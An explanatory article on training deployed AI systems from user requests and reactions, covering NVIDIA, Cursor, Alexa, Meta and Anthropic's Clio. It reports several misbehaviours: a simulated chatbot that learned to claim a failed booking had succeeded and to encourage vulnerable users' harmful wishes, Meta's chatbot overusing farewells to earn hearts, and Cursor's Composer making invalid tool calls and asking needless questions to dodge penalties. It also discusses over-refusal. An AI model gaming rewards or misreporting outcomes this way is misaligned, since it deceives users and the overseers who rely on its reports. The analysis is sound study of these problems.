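# User Demand and What a Deployed AI Learns Next

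## How users' requests and reactions enter training

When an AI system is in public or office use, a deployment log records what people ask it and how they react to its answers. For training purposes, user demand means these requests and whatever reactions the developer can observe. Developers use the log to choose new training data, to reward some kinds of answer over others, and to decide what the system should be able to do next. Search engines and recommender systems have long learned from their users, but the practice has wider effects with language models, because the training that corrects a wrong answer can also change a system's tone or how readily it contradicts people.

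### One question, from failure to fix

A user asked NVInfo AI, the chip maker NVIDIA's in-house assistant, how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has. The assistant replied that it did not have enough information. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened to the question next.

NVInfo AI serves more than 30,000 employees. A language model called the router reads each question and passes it to one of seven specialised components, including one for cafeteria menus, one for regional holiday calendars and one for company policies. The router sent the vacation question to the holiday calendar component, but the answer was in the company policies.

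The system logged the question, its reply, the component it had chosen and the time each step took. The user clicked thumbs-down, which is explicit feedback, a reaction given as a rating. NVInfo AI also tracked implicit feedback, which a developer infers from behaviour such as asking again or abandoning the session. Developers differ widely in how much of this they keep. NVIDIA's own rules restricted storing complete question-and-answer pairs, while developers of the big consumer chatbots are less restrictive. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the policies of six large US developers as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely.

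A thumbs-down marks a query that the system refused, could not do, or answered unhelpfully, but it does not show which part of the system failed. NVInfo AI collected 495 thumbs-downs in three months, and NVIDIA's team traced 26 to the router. The team also had a second language model look for misrouted questions. It flagged 140, of which 32 (23%) were real errors. Shukla and colleagues report that this model detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, but 77% is the share of its flags that were wrong. Human experts supplied the corrections for the routing errors.

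The team added those 32 corrections to 729 existing examples and removed duplicates, which left 685. It trained a smaller router on 60% of them and tested it on the rest. The small model sent 14% of test questions to the right place before training and 96% afterwards. The old router, almost nine times as large, also scored 96%, so the loop did not raise measured accuracy, but it cut the delay to about a third. The new router also handled this question correctly, passing it to the policies component, which answered from the Canada vacation policy.

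NVIDIA's team recommends releasing such a change to a small group first and being able to restore the old version. After release, the new router handles new questions, and users' reactions are added to the log. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the same feedback loop for models that learn from their own deployments, and calls it a virtuous cycle in which better models produce better records, which train better models. This works as long as the records measure the right thing.

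### What training changes

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that determine which word it is likely to produce next. Training adjusts these weights. A checkpoint is a saved version of them that a developer can test, release or go back to.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples that show the right answer. NVIDIA's router learned this way. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each response, not a right answer. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that to train ChatGPT this way, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the weights so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

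The score can come straight from users. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If a suggestion has a chance *p* of acceptance, showing it earns on average

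0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will keep quiet whenever it estimates the chance at less than one in four. Users supply the accepting and rejecting. Cursor's engineers supplied the two numbers, and with them the threshold.

Most answers never get a rating, so developers often train a separate reward model on the rated answers to predict how good any answer is, then use its scores to train the main model. Preference tuning is the broader term for training that makes approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely, with or without a reward model. At Airbnb, for instance, customer-support staff choose between two drafts of a reply, and the pairs of chosen and rejected drafts become training data.

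Developers test a new version before release, partly offline on fixed sets of questions and partly on real people. In an A/B test, the developer gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their reactions. OpenAI runs its A/B tests on a small number of users, after safety checks that can block a launch. A step that a change cannot pass until a person or a test approves it is better called a gate than a checkpoint, because "checkpoint" also means a saved model.

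Training on users' messages differs from a chatbot remembering a user. If a user mentions owning a black cat, a system can save "I have a black cat" in a text file and read it back in the next conversation, without changing the model's weights or affecting anyone else's chatbot. Even a correction usually affects only the conversation in which the user made it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. The model can now do better in that conversation because the complaint is part of its input. To make the improvement last, the paper's method compares the probability of each word of the bad reply before and after the model has seen the complaint, then trains the model to give lower probability to the words whose probability fell.

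Such a change reaches everyone who uses those weights, even though the preference behind it may apply only to some tasks. A user who wants a one-word answer about water may want a page about mortgages. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that one user message may imply several changes, each suited to different tasks, or may give no reliable basis for a lasting change. Kleine Buening and colleagues also adapted weights to the tastes of single simulated users, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that weight training can refine how an agent uses its stored experience. But in a product where all users share one model, only a change to the weights changes the model for everyone.

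### What demand can steer

User demand can affect which data a developer collects. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Airbnb system that drafts replies for support staff using a store of policies and guides. When staff rely on something the system failed to find, they flag it, and Airbnb uses it to train the next version to retrieve it. This is about as harmless as steering by demand gets, because customers' problems affect only which topics the developer collects data on, while an employee who knows the policy decides what counts as the answer.

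Demand can also determine which behaviour earns a reward, and the result depends on which user reactions are counted. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the drafts that staff clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation accuracy fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred drafts that the same staff had actually adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation accuracy was 0.137.

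Users may also ask for abilities that the assistant can't gain through rewards for good answers alone. Suppose NVIDIA's employees, having learned how many vacation days they have, start asking the assistant to book them. Someone would have to connect it to the personnel system and give it permission to make changes there. A mistake would then alter a person's records, whereas before it would only have produced a bad answer. In the log, these requests would look much like any other failed query.

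In all three cases the developer can treat demand as evidence or as authority. If demand is evidence, someone still has to work out what it shows about people's needs. NVIDIA treated its thumbs-downs this way and narrowed 140 suspected errors to 32. Airbnb did the same even with examples from trained staff, using an automatic filter to remove about a third of them before the reply-writing model learned from them. Demand treated as authority determines what the system becomes, because whatever people approve of is by definition what the training should produce. Few developers would say this outright. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had become too eager to please, OpenAI wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". But computing a reward from clicks gives users some authority whether or not anyone intends it, since no one reviews individual clicks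 before they change the model's weights.

### History: 2019 and 2022

Learning after deployment began before ChatGPT. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimated from each user message whether the person was satisfied. If so, the message became an example for the bot to imitate. If not, the bot apologised, asked "What should I have said instead?" and learned to predict the reply. The researchers periodically retrained it on everything collected.

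The researchers measured how often the bot could pick the correct next line out of 20 candidates. Adding the new material to 20,000 ordinary training examples raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%, while adding it to the full 131,000 raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Two secondary findings have held up. Users' reactions were a far better indicator of the bot's mistakes than the bot's own uncertainty. Training the bot on its own replies also lowered accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%, even when the researchers kept only replies that seemed to have satisfied people. The users were paid crowdworkers, though, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the public would behave.

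In 2022, Meta put the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a website open to adults in the United States. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a short menu of reasons (off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam). Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, called this continual learning, but added in a footnote that training would happen in successive large batches rather than live. The chatbot also kept a text memory of each conversation partner, separate from its weights; the black cat above is their example. The gains they reported came from the feedback of crowdworkers in a controlled setting, and they planned to use the public conversations to train later releases.

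### From months to hours

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year to May 2025. Airbnb took three months per update when annotators labelled past conversations in spreadsheets. It cut that to weeks by collecting the judgements from 40 support staff while they worked. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the edit suggestions in its Copilot coding assistant, some aimed at specific complaints from developers. It puts every candidate through offline tests, internal use and A/B tests.

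Cursor is much faster. Releasing a Tab checkpoint and gathering the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the whole cycle for Cursor's coding agent takes about five. Cursor hurries partly because the update rule behind Tab is exact only for data that the current model produced, so each change to the weights makes the old data a little stale. At that speed, people can't read through the feedback. Shukla and colleagues found that reviewing 250 thumbs-downs by hand was already unworkable at scale in a system that received some 2,000 distinct questions a week, and Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

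### Listening and obeying

The argument for training on users' requests and reactions is that other sources of data reflect users less well. Paid annotators follow instructions, and Shuster and colleagues argue that those instructions shape the data, which is unlikely to match what the public wants. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, can also differ from what users ask for. *RealSWE* (2026) compared real requests to coding agents with those in SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, and found that real users mostly gave casual commands, while the test mostly used formal descriptions. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate benchmarks lean towards science and fact lookup, while people asking chatbots about the climate want broader knowledge they can apply, with structured explanations. A model tuned only to annotators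 and benchmarks can therefore score well and still be bad at what users need. Developers could try to simulate users instead, but Jackson and colleagues, writing about Cursor's coding agent, concede that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. User feedback also costs nothing to collect.

The argument against training an AI to follow user feedback is that people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them, or that are false in ways they cannot see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give honest reports of the error lower ratings, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.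 In a therapy-style chat where only 2% of users were easily led, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice. Other language models played the users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems, so the results do not show how often this happens in real products. The booking case hardly depends on the simulation, however, because a real traveller who is told that the ticket is booked will also approve of the answer before discovering the error.

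## From failed queries to a list of what to learn

A traveller who wrongly believes that a ticket is booked doesn't complain, but many other failures leave traces in the log. The model refuses, or the user rephrases the request, complains or gives up. To turn these traces into a data-collection plan, developers detect likely failures, group similar requests, estimate how often the model fails on each group, rank the groups, and commission or generate training examples for the top-ranked ones. Software can do most of this, but the ranking depends on a number that isn't in the logs.

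### Alexa and the repeated request

By 2019 Amazon had automated the whole sequence for its voice assistant, Alexa. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a customer who wants the band Imagine Dragons, but Alexa transcribes the request as "play maj and dragons" and finds no such artist. Some customers gave up after such an error. Others repeated the request more clearly and got their music, which gave Alexa a correction it could use for everyone else.

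The system cut three months of anonymised logs into sessions with no more than 45 seconds between requests. It grouped different wordings by how Alexa interpreted them, so that several ways of asking for one album counted together. A session failed if it ended with the customer saying "stop" or with Alexa unable to help, and otherwise it succeeded. For each request the system then scored every possible replacement:

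score = (chance that people who start with the original go on to the replacement) × (chance that the replacement succeeds)

If the best score beat the original request's success rate, Alexa silently swapped in the replacement. In an A/B test, the swaps cut failures by more than 30%. Three months after release, swaps that clearly helped outnumbered those that clearly hurt by 11.8 to 1. One harmful swap changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne". The researchers suspect that customers who couldn't get the album they wanted had settled for a similar one, which the log recorded as a success. A separate check blocked swaps that did worse than leaving the request alone.

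The design had a flaw that took longer to surface. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes a request that Alexa mishears as "play theme" and learns to replace with "play team by lorde". Customers then stop rephrasing, so "play theme" starts to look to the system like a request that works. The system drops the replacement, the failures return, and the cycle repeats. The researchers fixed this by comparing how a request performs with and without its replacement. Any developer who takes a group off the list because its failures have stopped can make the same mistake.

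This loop could run almost entirely on user demand, because customers supplied corrections as well as complaints, and a mistake usually meant only that they heard the wrong song.

### Reading reactions in chat

People can be unhappy with an essay in many more ways than with a song, and they seldom supply the essay they wanted, so developers combine several weak signals. *TRACE* (2026), a system for diagnosing failures in AI agents, uses a typical checklist. It gives full weight to a thumbs-down, a tool error or an abrupt exit, and a weight of 0.8 or 0.5 to signs that a model has to infer from the text, such as rephrasing, frustration or a sudden change of topic. It multiplies each weight by its confidence in the signal and investigates any session whose largest product is at least 0.7. Signals with a weight of 0.5 therefore can't trigger an investigation on their own, however many a session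 contains.

An abrupt exit from an ordinary chatbot shouldn't get full weight as a sign of a poor reply, because most people who get what they came for also leave without saying anything. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) treats quitting as a sign of a poor reply, but only as a "coarse proxy".

Complaints are more informative, when software can find them. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for feedback that people give unprompted during a chat. They sorted it into five types: repeating or rephrasing, correcting an error, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. One of the researchers read 223 conversations by hand and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them. Repeating or rephrasing was the most common type, with 37 cases, and praise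 was the least common, with nine.

They then had a language model do the reading. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were right, so 57% of its flags were wrong. It found 58% of the feedback. Some of the false alarms were debatable. A user who had asked a chatbot how it worked then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?", which might be a new question or a hint that the first answer left something out. The method produced 173,859 examples when run on a million conversations.

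*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) set a harder test by labelling every user message after the first in about a hundred conversations. Its model found only 36% of the feedback. Both experiments used models that are now old, but better models may not help much, because the dissatisfaction often isn't in the text. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that disappointed them. The task was to detect the disappointment from the user's next message. Guessing scored 17.8%, the best method scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1, a far larger model, scored 26%. One disappointed user, who had asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, just typed "SHORTER". Another user was content and changed the subject, which GPT-5.1 mistook for a complaint.

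Asking users how their conversations went makes failures easier to understand. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), users wrote a note about each conversation, and most of the 45 failures in 194 conversations made sense only with the note. One user complained that the text "still sounded very AI", which would not have been clear from the transcript.

A developer can also have a model judge conversations directly instead of relying on users' reactions. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, did this with 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their model classed 62,557 as failures. The user gave no overt sign of trouble in 79% of these, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12%. The exact share of failures is somewhat uncertain because the definition was broad and no human checked the labels at that scale. When newer models answered 2,000 of the same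 opening prompts, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user was present to react.

### What a model misses and a user notices

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) tested whether developers still need users' reactions if a model can find failures that users don't mention. The researchers took good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and damaged each in four ways: swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a key name, or reversing a logical condition. One damaged answer told the user to delete every account in a database instead of only the inactive ones. A large model and a small one then tried to improve each answer, once with simulated feedback explaining the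 fix and once without. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real chats. Finally, they took the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a strong model which version was better.

| Answers | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only real fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86% | 96% | 55% |
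| Planted errors | Small | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real chats | Large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real chats | Small | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The title overstates the result, since the large model fixed 86% of the planted errors unaided. Models also predictably do better once someone has explained the fix. A smaller run gives more telling evidence. Models told only that their answer was wrong still improved, with the large model's success rate rising from 86% to 90% and the small model's from 49% to 60%. The real-chat figures are less reliable. They measure whether the new answer addressed the user's complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint, and human checkers agreed with the automatic verdicts only slightly more than chance.

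The judge's errors matter more for a list of failures. When the large model acted as judge, it picked the real fix 88% of the time on questions it could repair by itself, but 72% of the time on questions it could repair only with feedback. A model that scans the log will therefore tend to undercount failures where it is weak, which are the ones a developer most needs to find. These errors may also explain why Liu and colleagues, who relied on a model for scoring, found that answers rewritten with users' feedback scored no better than answers written from scratch.

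Users' complaints need filtering too. In the real chats, another model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A request to make a pasta recipe vegan, for example, should not change the recipe for everyone.

### Grouping conversations that nobody reads

A single failure rarely justifies new training data, so developers look for groups of similar failures. Reading millions of private conversations to find them would be impractical and unwelcome. To avoid this, the company behind Claude, Anthropic, built Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe as a way to study how people use the assistant without staff reading the chats.

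Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then groups them into clusters. It discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and a further check removes any that still contain private information. Staff see a map of topics, which they can colour by the share of refusals. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

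Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on a trial in which three outside research groups each used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations. The tool is sensitive to the wording of a question, and mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can look at the underlying chats. Anthropic removed one set of results from the Oxford group's data because it suspected that a badly phrased question had made them misleading.

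Counting failures for a data-collection plan is difficult. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warns against using the size of these clusters to measure how common something is, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in each, however small. Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable" and counting with fixed categories, then using the clusters to see what each category contains. The 94% accuracy figure doesn't show that counts of failures are reliable, because it covers topics, not judgements about how the model behaved.

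### Which group comes first

Suppose a developer has done all this and has three groups. People in group A want help with spreadsheet formulas, people in B want crossword answers, and people in C ask whether two medicines are safe to take together. To score each group, the developer multiplies the number of requests by the failure rate to get the number of failures, then multiplies that by how much one failure matters.

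| Group | Requests | Failure rate | Failures | Weight per failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: spreadsheets | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| B: crosswords | 2,000 | 80% | 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 |
| C: medicines | 500 | 60% | 300 | 50 | 15,000 |

Group B ranks first by failure rate, and group A ranks first by number of failures. If a failure in group C matters 50 times as much as one in the other groups, weighting failures by importance puts C first, with three times A's score.

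The weight of 50 doesn't come from the log, so someone has to judge how much harm a mistake could do. The strength of a user's reaction doesn't show this, because a spreadsheet user may swear at the model while someone given a dangerous answer about medicines thanks it. The judgement can be rough, since C ranks above A at any weight above about 17, but leaving it out is the same as setting every weight to 1.

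Detection errors can also reorder the list. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of good answers, it adds 4,750 false failures to A and only 10 to C. People also complain more about some subjects than others. Potts and Sudhof found visible failures most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and can check the result. If the log records half of A's failures but only one in twenty of C's, the counts become 2,500 and 15. Even with a weight of 50, C then scores only 750 and drops well below A. A developer can correct for this by having experts check a random sample of answers from each group, including those that drew no complaint. The sample still covers only people who asked, so the list will miss needs that never reach the log.

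Privacy rules may remove C before anyone can weigh it. Willison (2024), in *Clio*, reports that Anthropic aimed to show no cluster representing fewer than 1,000 users, and C has only 500 requests, so at most 500 users. Anthropic drops this minimum for safety investigations, so its staff could still find such a group, but only if they looked for it. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones.

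### When the refusal was right

Suppose there is also a group D, made up of 3,000 requests for help forging a prescription, and the model refuses 95% of them. If refusals count as failures, D has 2,850 failures and ranks ahead of the crosswords. The model should refuse these requests, but the people it refuses behave much like people it failed to help.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured part of this behaviour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did after refusals and after answers, using only prompts that a moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky. In 7 of 13 combinations of model and dataset, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one of them users seemed if anything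 more likely to continue, which Kireyev attributes to persistent people retrying the request. Leaving and retrying are both commonly treated as signs of failure, so a refusal can count as a failure either way. The method doesn't separate justified refusals from unjustified ones.

Praise has the same effect. Liu and colleagues noticed that users tend to praise a model when it goes along with an improper request. They also found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses, so correct refusals will hardly affect an overall failure rate. But these refusals are concentrated in a few groups, where they can make up almost all of the model's responses. A list sorted by failure rate would put those groups at the top.

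Refusals belong on the list because many are wrong. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety filters had flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and had also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Members of the Clio team, quoted by Willison, said they look at clusters with many refusals and decide which ones are "clearly an over-refusal". They use the log to find the refusals, then compare them with what the model ought to do. This works only by topic, because a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a lethal dose, and Clio can't establish what either intends.

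### Making the examples

Once the team found a topic where Claude refused too often, Anthropic hired people to write examples on it and generated others artificially. It did not train on the conversations that revealed the problem. This protects privacy and, as at Airbnb, means that users' reactions determine only the topic of the new examples.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, take the answers from the log as well. If a user complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical, their system turns the complaint into rules to write in plain language and stress the practical impact. The model rewrites its report to follow the rules, and the old and new versions become a pair for preference tuning. The system groups these pairs by request and rules, so that the model learns something fairly consistent from each group.

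The system then has to decide which groups to trust. The model predicts what rules a good answer should follow, without seeing the feedback, and the system compares these with the users' rules. If the two sets are close, it trains on the examples directly. If they are far apart, the users may be right about something the model hasn't learned, or they may be wrong, and Wang and colleagues argue that a self-improving system cannot in principle determine which. For those groups they train a separate critic that suggests changes to a draft. This limits the damage from bad feedback but doesn't settle who was right, which a pharmacist could do in a case like the medicines group.

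Retraining on new examples can also break what a model already does well. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that repairs small deployed models. The system collects confirmed failures and their corrections, along with a second set, 30% to 100% as large, of requests the model already handles well. It uses the second set to check that the model still handles those requests well after retraining, and it chooses them from answers that a person or a model has marked as correct. If the marker counts every refusal as a failure, the second set will contain no correct refusals, and the check cannot catch a retrained model that has started helping people forge prescriptions.

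## Training on users' reactions: methods and measured gains

Most of the systems described so far used people's reactions to find out what to teach the model, then got the right answers from another source. A developer can also train on the reactions themselves. Meta has done this with heart emojis, Cursor with accepted and rejected code, and several research groups with the messages people type after a disappointing answer. All of them report gains, and the companies measured theirs on real users.

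### Hearts at Meta

People who use Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to give it a heart, but only about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and then trained the chatbot to get more of them.

The team trained the reward model on a million examples, each with a reply, up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and a label for whether the user gave the reply a heart. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%. When given a reply that got a heart and one that didn't, the finished model scores the first higher 85% of the time.

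Developers usually train a reward model on two answers to the same question, but hearts come from unrelated conversations, so the model could learn to rate a reply highly just because the user was in a good mood. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by splitting up the pairs in a public dataset and training on the separate answers. Accuracy at picking the better answer fell by only 3%.

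The reward model predicted the results of live A/B tests very well. For each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the team averaged the model's predicted hearts over 10,000 fixed prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the A/B test results. Ten versions is a small sample, and the true correlation could plausibly be nearer 0.8, but that would still be high enough to be useful. Meta can estimate before a release whether a new version will get more or fewer hearts. However, none of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, and predictions that work on ordinary models can fail on a model trained to score well on them.

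The team then trained three versions of the chatbot, using separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the answer that the reward model scored highest more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot from moving too far from its starting point. Meta then ran an A/B test of the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

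| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Wrong refusals | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Heart reactions rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The larger gain is solid, but the smaller one has a confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many.

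### What the extra hearts cost

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, but replies did not get longer. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people already gave the most hearts. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style.

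Helpfulness fell by roughly 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a model trained on comparisons and has no natural zero. In the usual reading of such scores, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, which is a real loss but less alarming than 16% sounds. For the moderate version, they would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time.

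The reward model also gave low scores to some correct refusals, since users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Filtering such cases out of the data barely helped, so the team left them in and relied on the safety reward to offset them. This wasn't quite enough, and safety violations on the test prompts rose from 11.4% to nearly 13%, even at the lower weight. This is the same problem as the forged prescription, except that here the developer knew about it and had a separate reward to counter it.

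The aggressive version also overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and when one user typed gibberish it answered each message with another goodbye. The moderate version once responded to a greeting by telling the user how nice it had been to chat. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and trace it to the training data, where people often gave a heart to close a conversation and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. They report no visible hacking in the moderate version, but its rate of "bye" had nearly tripled.

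People do give more hearts to farewells, as the reward model predicted, so a more accurate predictor would have the same flaw. But the farewells can't account for much of the gain. If about 2% more messages include a goodbye, and each is twice as likely as average to get a heart, total hearts rise by about 2%, out of the 28% that Meta measured. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, so Meta could suppress the farewells and keep nearly all of the improvement. One remedy the team proposes is to reward hearts only when the helpfulness model also rates the answer highly, which would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not at the start.

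The benefit of the extra hearts is less clear. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with loyalty. When hearts made up 10 percentage points more of a new user's first-day reactions to the chatbot's messages, the odds that the user was active in the second week were 8% higher. But ten points is a hundred times the normal rate of hearts, and people who like a chatbot will both give hearts and come back. Even if hearts caused people to return and the effect was proportional, the aggressive version's gain of 0.028 points would raise the odds by about 0.02%. The A/B results cover hearts, not return visits, and Han and colleagues list retention and trust as signals to explore later.

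This is still a strong result for training on demand. A free signal changed a large chatbot's behaviour in a way that real users measurably liked, and at the lower weight the loss of helpfulness was small. The result supports letting hearts influence tone. Han and colleagues recommend using the heart score to approve releases only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it would put too much weight on sounding positive.

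### Accepted and rejected edits at Cursor

Cursor's Tab gets far more reactions than a chatbot, because a programmer either accepts or rejects each suggestion it shows. To avoid showing bad suggestions, GitHub's Copilot had once used a separate filter that scored each one on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues instead wanted Tab itself to learn when to make no suggestion, using the reward with the 25% threshold.

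They used a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning, which changes the weights in the direction of

average of [ reward × ∇ log *p*(suggestion | code) ]

where *p* is the probability that the model makes that suggestion for that code, and ∇ log *p* is the direction in which to move the weights to make it more likely. An accepted suggestion has a positive reward, so the weights move towards it. A rejected one has a negative reward, so they move away.

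The average has to be taken over the current model's own suggestions. If the log comes from a version of Tab that completed one line at a time, and the model has since started completing whole functions, the log contains almost no whole functions and can't show whether programmers want them. Data from the current model is called on-policy, and data from any other model is off-policy. Cursor needs on-policy data, so it has to release each new version to users before the next training step, partly to find out how they react to it.

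The resulting Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Programmers got about as much useful code as before with a fifth fewer interruptions, which is a real improvement, though a narrower one than the 28% rise in acceptance might suggest.

In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described the same approach for Composer, the agent that carries out whole coding tasks. Each cycle gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. The new version must pass a set of automatic tests before Cursor releases it. A cycle takes five hours, which keeps the data almost fully on-policy, meaning that nearly all of it comes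 from the version being trained. The signal is still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of interactions.

An A/B test of Composer 1.5 found that the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and that delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest and were published without starting rates or margins of error, but they could add up if Cursor can repeat them several times a week. However, an agent can increase the share of its edits that survive by attempting only easy ones, just as Tab could raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions.

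### Two hacks, and who caught them

Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. One was to make invalid tool calls. Agents call tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded any training example in which a call was invalid. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, so the example was discarded and Composer received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

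In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if the team hadn't changed the reward.

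Tab worked well because it could avoid a likely penalty by showing nothing. That is the right behaviour for Tab, since the programmer just carries on typing. The same feature made these hacks possible in Composer. It could avoid a likely penalty by making a broken tool call or asking a question, but its user then didn't get the work they had asked for.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want to get something done and are less forgiving, so "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report". The argument has some merit, since a programmer will get annoyed if an agent keeps asking pointless questions, whereas a simulated task may not include anyone who would react.

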